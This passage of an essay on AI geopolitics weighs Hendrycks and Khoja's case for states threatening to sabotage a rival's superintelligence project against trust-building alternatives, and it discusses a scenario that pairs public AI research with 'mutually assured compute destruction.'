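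Hendrycks and Khoja base their case for threats partly on the claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks how states might deliberately build trust. But they also find that trust is hardest to build when the rival's victory looks certain, which gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support, because a threat may then be the only option left. While the outcome is still in doubt, open preparations for sabotage could raise a rival's estimate of *p* and make an early attack more likely.

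AI 2040's *Plan A*, a recent scenario by a group of AI forecasters, proposes combining transparency with a threat. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction," which, as the name suggests, would let each side destroy the other's computing power. Public research would make it hard for anyone to gain a secret lead, and the threat would discourage anyone from leaving the arrangement. This is more coherent than a threat alone, because a country that cooperates has evidence that its rivals are not pulling ahead. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and in May 2026 Trump would not sign an executive order that he thought might interfere with that lead.
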